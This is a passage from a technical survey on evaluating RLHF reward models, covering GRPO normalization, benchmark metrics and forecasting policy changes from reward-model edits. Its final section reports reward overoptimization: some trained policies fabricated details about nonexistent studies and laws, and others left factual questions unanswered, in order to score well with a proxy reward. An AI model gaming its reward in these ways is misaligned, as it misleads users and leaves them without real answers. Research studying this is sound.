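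Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards removes only part of the variance effect when the variance comes from the policy rather than the reward scale. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the policy is right with probability $p$, so the reward variance is $p(1-p)$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, the gradient for the prompt is proportional to $p(1-p)$ without the division and to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. The gradient for a prompt with $p = 0.01$ is therefore about 25 times smaller than for one with $p = 0.5$ without the division, but only about five times smaller with it.

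But when a group's scores are nearly equal, their differences may be mostly noise, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes them as large as the differences on any other prompt. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in the normalized gradient has a lower limit inversely proportional to the reward variance. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes the result in image generation, where common reward models give almost identical scores to images from the same prompt. Training then optimizes for meaningless differences, and image quality falls as the score rises. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, dropped the division for this reason.

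Whether the division helps overall seems to depend on the setting. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) found that the division improved training at 1.5 billion parameters, mainly in a middle phase when variances differed widely between prompts. At 7 billion parameters, it made no statistically clear difference.

Razin and colleagues repeated the test of the four public reward models with GRPO. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance of the four. It had been almost level with the Tulu model under RLOO, but under GRPO it produced clearly the largest gain in gold reward (0.131, compared with 0.067 to 0.101 for the others). For Llama-3.2-1B, the Tulu model lost its lead, and the four models' gains were within error of each other. These results fit the expectation that variance matters less under GRPO, though four reward models are too few to establish it.

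### Raising the variance deliberately

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, use the first theorem as the basis for a training method, GRPOVI. Before each GRPO update, it replaces the scores $r_1 \ge \dots \ge r_n$ in a group with new scores $z_1 \ge \dots \ge z_n$ that maximize

$$\sum_i p_i z_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i z_i = \sum_i p_i r_i, \qquad m \le z_i \le M.$$

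The weight $p_i$ is the starting policy's probability of response $i$, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. The lowest and highest allowed scores are $m$ and $M$. Since the weighted mean is fixed, maximizing the sum of squares maximizes the variance. Yang and colleagues prove that the solution has at most three distinct values. Some top responses get $M$, some bottom ones get $m$, and any in between share one value.

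For four equally likely responses and scores limited to the range from 0 to 1, the change looks like this:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.035 |
| Adjusted score | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.180 |
| Original GRPO advantage | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.00 | −1.60 | 1 |
| Adjusted GRPO advantage | 1.41 | 0.47 | −0.94 | −0.94 | 1 |

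The adjustment raises the variance of the scores fivefold, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages have a variance of 1 with or without the adjustment and only their spacing changes. Response 3 goes from neutral to as bad as response 4, so the method also discards the reward model's higher score for response 3.

The weights are probably far from equal for real responses, because the probabilities of long texts can differ by many orders of magnitude. One response may have nearly all the weight in its group. Since the mean is fixed, that response's score then stays almost unchanged, while the scores of all better responses move to $M$ and those of all worse responses move to $m$.

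Yang and colleagues tested GRPOVI on a Pythia policy, with GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B as reward models, eight responses per prompt and ArmoRM as the gold reward. Averaged over four runs, GRPOVI reached a higher gold reward than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps, on both training and test prompts. They attribute the gain to higher reward variance, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the extra variance, so the change in the spacing of the rewards is a more likely cause. They did not compare the two methods without that division.

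The Princeton theorem concerns fixed scores, so it does not justify adding random noise to raise their variance, although *ReDit* (2025) cites it for that purpose. Noise that has a mean of zero and is independent of the response cancels out of the exact gradient, so it adds variance but no information about which responses are better. *ReDit*'s noise did make training on mathematics problems more stable, but the theorem does not explain why.

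## Do benchmark metrics predict the trained policy? The Preference Proxy Evaluations study

Developers want to choose a reward model before they pay for a training run, so they need measurements that predict how good the trained policy will be. Razin and colleagues used another reward model to judge their trained policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained one policy with each of nine reward models, collected votes on the policies from visitors to Chatbot Arena, and checked which measurements of the reward models predicted the votes. They released the measurements as a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

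### Nine reward models, nine policies

All nine policies started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Chatbot Arena and the rest from two sets of exam and mathematics questions. Every reward model scored the same 128,000 responses. For each prompt, each reward model's top-scoring response became the chosen one, and its response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The rank was the same for all nine reward models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on these pairs then produced policies that differed only in which reward model had ranked the responses.

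Over six days in September 2024, Arena users cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons among these policies and three unmodified Llama models. The team converted the votes into Arena Scores, which work like Elo ratings.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Agreement with the human ranking of 20 language models | Arena Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
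| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The starting policy scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Only the first four policies were clearly better than the starting policy. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst, which corresponds to a win rate of about 56% against it, so the differences to be predicted were small.

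### Which metrics predicted the votes

PPE has two test sets. The first contains 16,038 earlier votes by Arena users on pairs of responses from 20 language models. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each, all from the same language model. On the second set, a good reward model scores correct answers above incorrect ones.

The published scores of the nine reward models give these correlations with the Arena Scores of their policies:

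| Metric | Test data | Correlation with Arena Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | human votes | 0.71 |
| Area under the ROC curve (how well scores separate correct from incorrect answers) | checkable answers | 0.63 |
| Pairwise accuracy | checkable answers | 0.60 |
| Highest share of correct answers reached in best-of-n, up to n = 32 | checkable answers | 0.59 |
| Separability (share of language-model pairs ranked with non-overlapping confidence intervals) | human votes | 0.40 |
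| Match between predicted and actual win rates of each language model | human votes | 0.33 |
| Confidence agreement (whether confident rankings of language models match the voters') | human votes | 0.12 |
| Kendall rank correlation over the 20 language models | human votes | 0.06 |
| Spearman rank correlation over the 20 language models | human votes | −0.05 |
| Brier score of the predicted ranking (lower is better) | human votes | −0.06 |

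Plain accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the trained policy's quality. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations overall. When they split the human votes into categories such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts, a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

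PPE does not test whether margins are calibrated, for example whether a margin of 1 between two responses corresponds to a 73% win rate. Separability, confidence agreement and the Brier score could be mistaken for such tests, but in PPE they evaluate the ranking of 20 language models.

The rank correlations fail to predict policy quality because ranking language models involves averaging a reward model's preferences over many prompts, so errors on individual pairs cancel. They don't cancel in training, where the reward model has to compare single responses. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B produced the best ranking of the 20 language models but had the worst accuracy on single pairs, and its policy finished near the bottom. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account of the project by Frick and colleagues, therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation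 to choose an automatic evaluator of language models.

### What nine policies and DPO can show

With nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.95. The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which were the most accurate and trained the best policies. Among the other seven, the correlation between accuracy and Arena Score is only 0.28. Four of the benchmark's creators had also worked on Athene. The team compared many combinations of metrics and domains, so chance probably inflated the highest correlations.

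DPO also favours accuracy as a predictor. The training data recorded which of two responses a reward model ranked higher but not the margin, so the scale of the scores and reward variance could affect the policy only through the order. The responses all came from the starting policy, so the reward models never had to score the unfamiliar responses that a policy produces during reinforcement learning. A badly calibrated model, or one with a rare exploitable error, would have done less damage here than in PPO. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may need different properties in a reward model.

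Voters' preference for long answers also complicates the results. A baseline that always prefers the longer response agrees with 59.8% of the human votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models achieve. Nemotron-4-340B was the most accurate of the nine on pairs where voters preferred the shorter response, but its policy came last. Some of the accuracy that predicted Arena Scores may therefore reflect a shared preference for length. Adjusting the Arena Scores for style slightly lowered the correlations for human votes but not those for checkable answers.

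Surprisingly, scores on RewardBench, the older accuracy benchmark, correlated negatively with the Arena Scores. The team had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so the comparison covers only the top of that leaderboard. Among models with nearly equal scores, other differences can easily outweigh the difference in score.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

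Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the same question without human judges. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each, and optimized a policy against each one. Then they treated each reward model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 pairs of proxy and gold. They measured the outcome by

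$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimized against the proxy and $\pi^*$ the one optimized against the gold reward itself. If optimizing against the gold reward gains 2.0 points and optimizing against the proxy gains 1.5, the ratio is 0.75. Adding a constant to all gold scores or multiplying them by one leaves the ratio unchanged.

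Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs had a Spearman correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-n with 1,280 samples and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because proxies with similar accuracy led to quite different policies, but Frick and colleagues present a correlation close to 0.75 as a success. Correlations of that size are far better than chance, but a developer who picks the most accurate reward model may well miss the best policy.

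The 90 pairs also come from only ten reward models and ten policies per method, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent pairs would. In a follow-up that varied the KL penalty, the correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, down from 0.61 in the main experiment.

Sampling the test responses from the policy's own starting model did not reliably make accuracy a better predictor of the outcome. The quality of the responses mattered more. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the test paired middling responses with poor ones, and for PPO when it paired the best responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues reason that PPO pushes the policy further, so how accurately the reward model scores very good responses matters more. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the mathematics outcome under best-of-n but only 0.15 under PPO, where training on one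 kind of prompt also changes the answers to others.

The study also tested calibration directly, which few studies of policy outcomes have done. The table gives Spearman correlations with the outcome. All rows except the first use five responses per prompt.

| Measurement of the reward model | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.67 |
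| Gold reward of the response it picks out of five | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) of predicted preferences | 0.17 | 0.06 |

ECE had almost no predictive value, but the design of the experiment made that result likely. Best-of-n ignores the scale of the scores, and so does the optimal policy when there is no KL penalty. The gold labels were also deterministic, since the response with the higher gold reward always won. A proxy that ordered every pair correctly and predicted 80% each time would have an ECE of 0.2, even though it would be nearly ideal for best-of-n. The finding is good evidence against using ECE to choose a reward model for these two procedures, but it leaves open whether calibration to real human win rates matters when a KL penalty has to be balanced against the score.

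Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if the proxy's errors were independent and normal, as in the simple selection model described earlier. Let $d$ be the share of the proxy's predicted gain that is real. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}.$$

In this model, accuracy alone determines how much the predicted gain is overstated. About 21% of the predicted gain is real at 65% accuracy, half at 75%, and 79% at 85%. The actual reward models did not follow this curve. With one model as the gold reward, best-of-n rarely lowered the gold reward, but with another it did so for nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracy.

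### The accuracy paradox

Some reward errors help a policy improve, but accuracy and most other metrics count every error as harmful, as Shang and colleagues point out. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones.

The policies were T5 models with up to 770 million parameters that answered factual questions from a dataset with 3,853 training examples. The reward models were checkpoints from different stages of training, with accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. Policy training used PPO and stopped when the KL divergence passed a threshold.

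The evidence for a paradox is weak. Three other reward models scored the policies, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, barely above those of the best models being tested. The conclusion also depends on which combination of reward model and training length produced the highest score. If ten reward models were equally good and the results were noisy, the most accurate would come first only one time in ten. Chen and colleagues suggest that the better reward models gave more varied rewards, but for factuality the rewards varied less. Their results show that the most accurate checkpoint need not be the best, but not that moderate accuracy is preferable.

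### RewardBench 2 and the policy's lineage

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. Most prompts have four responses to choose from, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% on RewardBench. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original.

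The "Ties" category tests the size of margins as well as their sign. A typical prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so "red" and "green" are equally good answers. A reward model does well if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups exceeds the spread among the correct answers. Suppose a model scores "red" 3, "green" 1 and "brown" 0. Both correct answers outscore the incorrect one, but policy training would reward switching from green to red more than switching from brown to green. Multiplying the scores by a constant does not change this comparison, so the test works for reward models that use different scales.

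Malik and colleagues compared benchmark scores with best-of-n and PPO results. The scores correlated strongly with best-of-n performance, and *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar relationship between its own scores and best-of-n gains in coding and mathematics. For PPO, the scores were helpful but not enough to choose a reward model. A high-scoring reward model could still train a much worse policy if its base model came from a different lineage than the policy. A developer who picks the top model on a leaderboard may therefore do worse than one who picks a lower-ranked model from the policy's own lineage.

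They also found that training a reward model for more than one pass through the data can raise its benchmark score, although the usual practice is to stop after one. Extra passes tend to widen the margin between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, but accuracy does not measure the size of that margin.

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests whether a reward model's internal representations contain information about six dimensions of preference. It reports that its results correlate strongly with the quality of trained language models, but the method requires access to the reward model's internals.

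### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Many recent reward models are language models that compare two responses in writing and then name the better one, without returning a score. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, argue that such a judge can make the right choice for a bad reason, and that policy training then rewards the bad reason. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but does so because it has bullet points. A policy trained with that judge would learn to write bullet points.

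This argument came from comparing two judges with nearly equal accuracy. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B was right on 74.7% of pairs and Qwen3-14B on 74.1%. They were just as close on RewardBench 2 and on PPE's human votes. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

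To detect the difference in advance, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct choice and check whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive factor. The *fidelity score* is the share of pairs on which both the choice and the explanation are right. It was 30.6% for RRM-32B on HelpSteer3 and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

They then correlated both measures with the policies' average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and conversation.

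| Test set | Accuracy | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 |

Most of this contrast comes from one policy, the one trained with RRM-32B. Among the other six policies with published average scores, accuracy on HelpSteer3 has a correlation of 0.81 with the outcome, and the fidelity score has a correlation of 0.90. On PPE, the correlations are 0.65 for accuracy and 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still predicts better, and it flagged the judge that failed when accuracy did not, but a single failure is limited evidence for a general rule.

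Two of the judges, including the one that trained the best policy, were also trained with a reward for matching reference explanations, so their fidelity scores and their policies may have improved together for other reasons. The measure also depends on which factor Gemini identifies as decisive. Human annotators checked its verdicts on only 53 examples, where agreement was high (F1 of 0.90). The fidelity score cannot be computed for ordinary reward models, because they give no explanation to check.

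### More accurate judges, weaker policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that explanations do not always help in creative writing. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter language model on Reddit users' votes on stories and used it as the gold judge. They then trained smaller judges on pairs of stories that the gold judge had labelled. "Thinking" judges wrote out reasoning before giving a verdict, while "answer-only" judges gave just the verdict. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out stories.

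The team then used the judges in online DPO, which repeatedly samples new pairs of responses from the current policy and uses the judge to pick the preferred one. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the less accurate answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. Its average advantage over all eight settings was 126 Elo points, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%. In five settings, the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero.

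The same reversal appeared between checkpoints of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final version, which had 82.3%. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy, so judge size predicted policy quality more reliably here than accuracy did.

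The gold judge may have been biased towards the answer-only side, because it was also an answer-only model from the Qwen3 family. When a different language model compared the best policies from two settings, it chose the answer-only ones in 42 of 80 cases, which is indistinguishable from a tie. In one of these settings, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories began with the same line, so a high gold rating did not mean the writing was varied or original. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reversal can't be attributed to the written reasoning alone.

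### Why the correlations differ

Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the trained policy's performance well for Frick and colleagues but poorly (0.22) for Lai and colleagues. Frick and colleagues used DPO on a fixed set of responses and measured success by the votes of the same kind of users who had supplied the test labels. Lai and colleagues used PPO and measured success largely by mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. Accuracy predicts best when the test resembles the eventual use, and PPO moves the policy away from any fixed test set.

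The correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ in accuracy. Frick and colleagues' models spanned ten percentage points of accuracy, and Lai and colleagues' spanned less than four on HelpSteer3. Suppose accuracy and policy quality have a linear relationship with a correlation of 0.8 across all reward models. Among models with only a third of the original spread in accuracy, the correlation falls to about 0.41, although the relationship is unchanged. Developers who use leaderboards face a similarly narrow range, since they usually choose among models near the top.

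The small number of policies can explain much of the remaining difference between the studies' results. With seven policies, a correlation of 0.37 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.53 to 0.88, which includes the 0.71 that Frick and colleagues found for accuracy on human votes. Raychev and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025) as further evidence that accuracy on fixed data can be a poor guide to policy quality. Together, the studies support using accuracy to discard bad reward models, but they give little reason to trust a lead of one or two points. To choose among the remaining models, a developer probably has to train trial policies or examine how each reward model scores the policy's own samples.

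| Metric | What it needs | Outcome predicted | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human votes | Labelled pairs from similar users and prompts | Human votes after DPO (0.71) | Moderate: real voters, but nine policies, and two reward models drive the result |
| Accuracy against a gold reward | A gold reward model | Gold reward after best-of-n (0.75) or PPO (0.61) | Moderate: controlled, but ten closely related reward models |
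| RewardBench 2 score | Four responses per prompt, one correct | Best-of-n performance; PPO less reliably | Good for best-of-n; for PPO, the policy's lineage also matters |
| Ranking of language models | Human votes on many language models | None: near zero for votes after DPO | Weak: nine policies |
| ECE of predicted preferences | Margins and labelled pairs | Almost none for best-of-n (0.17) or PPO (0.06) | Weak: all-or-nothing labels and no KL penalty |
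| Fidelity score | Written explanations and reference explanations | Average benchmark score after PPO (0.92 to 0.96) | Suggestive: seven policies, one of which failed |

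## Forecasting a policy's response from its own samples

Accuracy gives a reward model the same score whatever the policy or purpose. But a developer who has just edited a reward model, for example to stop it favouring long answers, wants to know how the current policy will change if training continues with the new scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, try to predict this without a training run. They sample responses from the current policy and score them with the old and new reward models. Then they check whether the edit raised or lowered the scores of responses with more of some feature, such as headers.

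### Covariance within a prompt

Let $f(y)$ count a feature of a response. An idealized training step multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential of its advantage $A$, which is its score minus the policy's average score on that prompt:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta A(x,y)}.$$

For a small step size $\eta$, $e^{\eta A} \approx 1 + \eta A$. The advantages average to zero, so the probabilities still sum to about 1, and the mean of the feature becomes

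$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[f] \approx \mathbb{E}_t[f] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_t[fA] = \mathbb{E}_t[f] + \eta\,\text{Cov}_t(f, r).$$

The old reward model would move the feature by $\eta\,\text{Cov}(f, r_{\text{old}})$ and the new one by $\eta\,\text{Cov}(f, r_{\text{new}})$. With $\Delta r = r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}$, the effect of the edit is therefore

$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[f] \approx \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big].$$

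Wang and colleagues call the covariance term the *covariance predictor*. Early in training, $\kappa$ is roughly $\eta$ times the number of steps. At the KL-regularized optimum, the same formula holds to first order with $\kappa = 1/\beta$. (If the feature is the score itself, $\text{Cov}(r, r)$ is the reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied.)

Suppose a policy gives these four responses to a prompt with equal probability, and a developer considers two edits:

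| Response | Headers | Length (hundreds of tokens) | Old score | Change under edit 1 | Change under edit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 3.0 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The average response has 3 headers. We multiply each response's difference from that average by its change in score, then average the products. This gives a covariance of 0.9 for edit 1 and −0.7 for edit 2, so edit 1 should make headers more common and edit 2 should make them less common. For length, the covariances are 0.35 and −0.15. With $\eta = 0.1$, the forecast for edit 1 is 0.09 extra headers per response after one step, and the exact exponential formula gives 0.097.

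Both edits keep the order A, B, C, D, so the old model and both new ones have the same pairwise accuracy on these responses, whatever the labels are. The forecasts differ because they depend on the size of each change in score, which pairwise accuracy does not measure.

Computing the covariance within each prompt cancels any constant the reward model adds to all answers to that prompt, and such constants also cancel in training. If a new reward model added 2 points to every answer to a coding question, and coding answers were long, a covariance computed across all prompts together would wrongly predict longer answers.

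The scale of the reward scores affects the forecast, so the forecast has to use the same scores as training. In both, Wang and colleagues subtracted 6.639 from every retrained model's scores and divided the result by 2.161, the mean and standard deviation of the original proxy's scores. Dividing each model's scores by their own standard deviation in the forecast alone would have hidden real differences in how strongly the models change the policy.

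Unlike the idealized step, real training uses noisy gradients and an optimizer that rescales them. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a related covariance formula for entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's outputs are. It found that the formula's predictions correlated only weakly with the measured changes, and suggests that the mismatch between optimizers may be the cause. So the formula needs testing for the features a developer cares about.

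### Planted price changes

To run such a test, Wang and colleagues needed to know what each edit changed. They defined the *price* of a feature as the average drop in score when they deleted the feature from a response and kept every other character. They changed the prices of four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources.

They made the changes by retraining the proxy on its original 3,000 preference pairs plus about 3,000 extra pairs, most of which paired a response with a copy without one of the features. If the original proxy scored a response 1 point above its copy without headers, a label of $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ would keep the amount that headers add to the score unchanged. To raise that amount by 4 points, they used $\sigma(5) \approx 0.993$ instead. They also trained a placebo model on the same pairs with unshifted labels,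 to rule out retraining itself as the cause of any difference.

Eight treated reward models gave combinations of higher and lower rewards for the features. The researchers trained six starting policies, each with 1.7 billion parameters, against each of the eight models and the placebo, for a total of 54 runs of 200 steps each. Before the first run, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy and fixed all the forecasts.

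Their rival forecast, the *price predictor*, uses only the measured prices. If an edit changes the score by $\Delta p_j$ for each unit of feature $j$ and does nothing else, then

$$\text{Cov}(f_k, \Delta r) = \sum_j \text{Cov}(f_k, f_j)\,\Delta p_j.$$

The two predictors differ when an edit also changes scores for other reasons, or when the features' effects on the reward model's score aren't additive. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the original proxy's score by 0.174 standard deviations on average, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum of the separate effects.

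### How well the forecasts did

In two of the eight treated models, summaries earned more reward and headers earned less, and responses grew so long that by step 200, 48% of them in one model and 30% in the other had reached the length limit. Wang and colleagues excluded both models from the main analysis under a rule they had set in advance. That left 24 changes (six models times four features). For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign for all six starting policies.

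The covariance predictor got all 20 directions right, but this was an easy test. The researchers had raised or lowered the reward for each of these features, and the predictor based on those rewards also got all 20 right. The size of the changes in headers, list markers and length separates the two predictors better. The table gives the share of the squared change after 200 steps that each predictor explained, so a forecast of no change would score zero.

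| Experiment | Covariance predictor | Price predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Planted changes | 82% | 50% |
| Planted changes, with the reward spread made equal (three policies) | 66% | 59% |
| Planted changes, trained with GRPO (three policies) | 75% | 55% |
| Upgrades to better reward models (three policies) | 77% | 30% |

Most of the gap in the first row comes from length, where the covariance predictor explained 84% and the price predictor 7%. Length has no price of its own because it can't be removed while keeping the text. Yet models that rewarded headers more also gave higher scores to the longer responses that contained them. For headers, the price predictor did better (87% against 71%). The narrower gap in the second row suggests that part of the covariance predictor's advantage came from differences in reward scale. Leaving out the two runaway models did not inflate the covariance predictor's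 result, since with all eight models it explained 83% and the price predictor only 15%.

The figures in the table use coefficients $\kappa$ fitted to the outcomes, one per feature, so they show that the forecasts had the right proportions. For the upgrades, the researchers also made a true forecast of size, with $\kappa$ fixed from the planted changes. The upgrades replaced the original proxy with a Qwen reward model trained on 20,000 or 80,000 pairs, or with a Llama model trained on 20,000. The forecast explained 66% of the change and got all seven stable directions right. Its largest error was under the Llama model, where headers rose 3.5 times as much as predicted.

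Reflection AI used the same idea on a much larger scale while training Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour that appears in a fraction $q$ of responses, and whose responses score $g$ standard deviations above the others, changes its log-odds $L$ at a rate of

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,g\,q(1-q),$$

where $c$ is a constant fitted on one completed run. Exponential weights would move the log-odds at the same rate however common the behaviour is. In this version, which follows the ordinary policy gradient, a behaviour in 2% of responses moves about 13 times more slowly than one in half of them. A companion formula for the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs, compared with 0.46 for a forecast based only on the best result among several samples. Reflection AI also forecast whether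 training would amplify or suppress unwanted habits, such as unnecessary formatting, and changed its filters and rewards accordingly. The approach therefore doesn't seem limited to small models, although most of the controlled evidence comes from them.

### How far training stops short of the optimum

The fitted coefficients for headers, list markers and length were between 41 and 49. These runs used a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.005$, for which first-order theory predicts a coefficient of $1/\beta = 200$ at the optimum. After 200 steps, the policies had therefore moved about a quarter of the predicted distance.

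They might simply have needed more time. Suppose a feature's price rises by $p$ and training gives the feature an exponential weight $\theta$. The reward pushes $\theta$ up and the KL penalty pulls it back, so that $\dot\theta = \eta(p - \beta\theta)$ and the change in the feature is

$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[f](t) \approx \frac{1 - e^{-\eta\beta t}}{\beta}\,\text{Var}(f)\,p.$$

The first steps should not depend on $\beta$, but the final change and the time it takes to approach it should both be proportional to $1/\beta$. To test this, Wang and colleagues increased the penalties on headers and list markers and trained for 400 steps with three KL coefficients.

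| KL coefficient | Final change (formatting elements per response) | Time constant (steps) | Initial change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |

The initial speed was about the same, as predicted. But quadrupling $\beta$ only halved the final change, which should have fallen to a quarter. Too little training can't explain this, because the changes had levelled off. The curves fit a model in which something else in training also limits how far the policy moves, as if the KL coefficient were $\beta + \beta_0$ with $\beta_0 \approx 0.0065$. Wang and colleagues suggest finite step sizes or clipped updates as possible causes.

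If this model is right, rescaling the scores and changing the KL coefficient have different effects in practice, although they are equivalent at the optimum. Doubling the scores would double the final change, while halving $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.0025 would raise it by only 28%. A developer who switches to a reward model with a larger scale therefore could not fully undo the effect by raising $\beta$ in proportion.

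However, the evidence for a single fixed $\beta_0$ is mixed. In a later experiment with a price rise and an equal price cut, the estimate was 0.0029 after the rise and zero after the cut.

### Forecasting overoptimization

The feature in the formula can be any number attached to a response, including the error of the reward model. In Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, an earlier paper from the same group, *rent* is the proxy reward minus the gold reward:

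$$\rho(x,y) = z_p(x,y) - z_g(x,y).$$

The term comes from economics, where it means income gained without any real contribution. The subtraction requires a common unit, so the group standardized all scores on one fixed set of responses. The gold reward is the average score from two larger Skywork reward models.

By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was rent, while the gold reward mostly levelled off. Some rent is unavoidable with an imperfect proxy. The proxies' scores had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold reward, which alone would make about 29% of the gain rent in the simple model with independent normal errors. The rest depended on what each proxy rewarded. Policies trained with a Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions. Policies trained with a Llama proxy rarely did, but left 67% or more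 of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

Wang and colleagues forecast an edit's effect on rent by computing the within-prompt covariance of $\rho$ with $\Delta r$. This method doesn't require guessing which feature the policy will exploit, but it does require a gold score for every sample. The table shows the six planted edits in order of forecast rent. It leaves out resource lists, which few responses contained.

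| Headers | List markers | Summaries | Forecast (covariance) | Change in rent, steps 20–30 | Change in rent, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| higher | lower | higher | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| higher | lower | lower | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| higher | higher | higher | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| higher | higher | lower | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 |
| lower | lower | lower | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 |
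| lower | higher | lower | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 |

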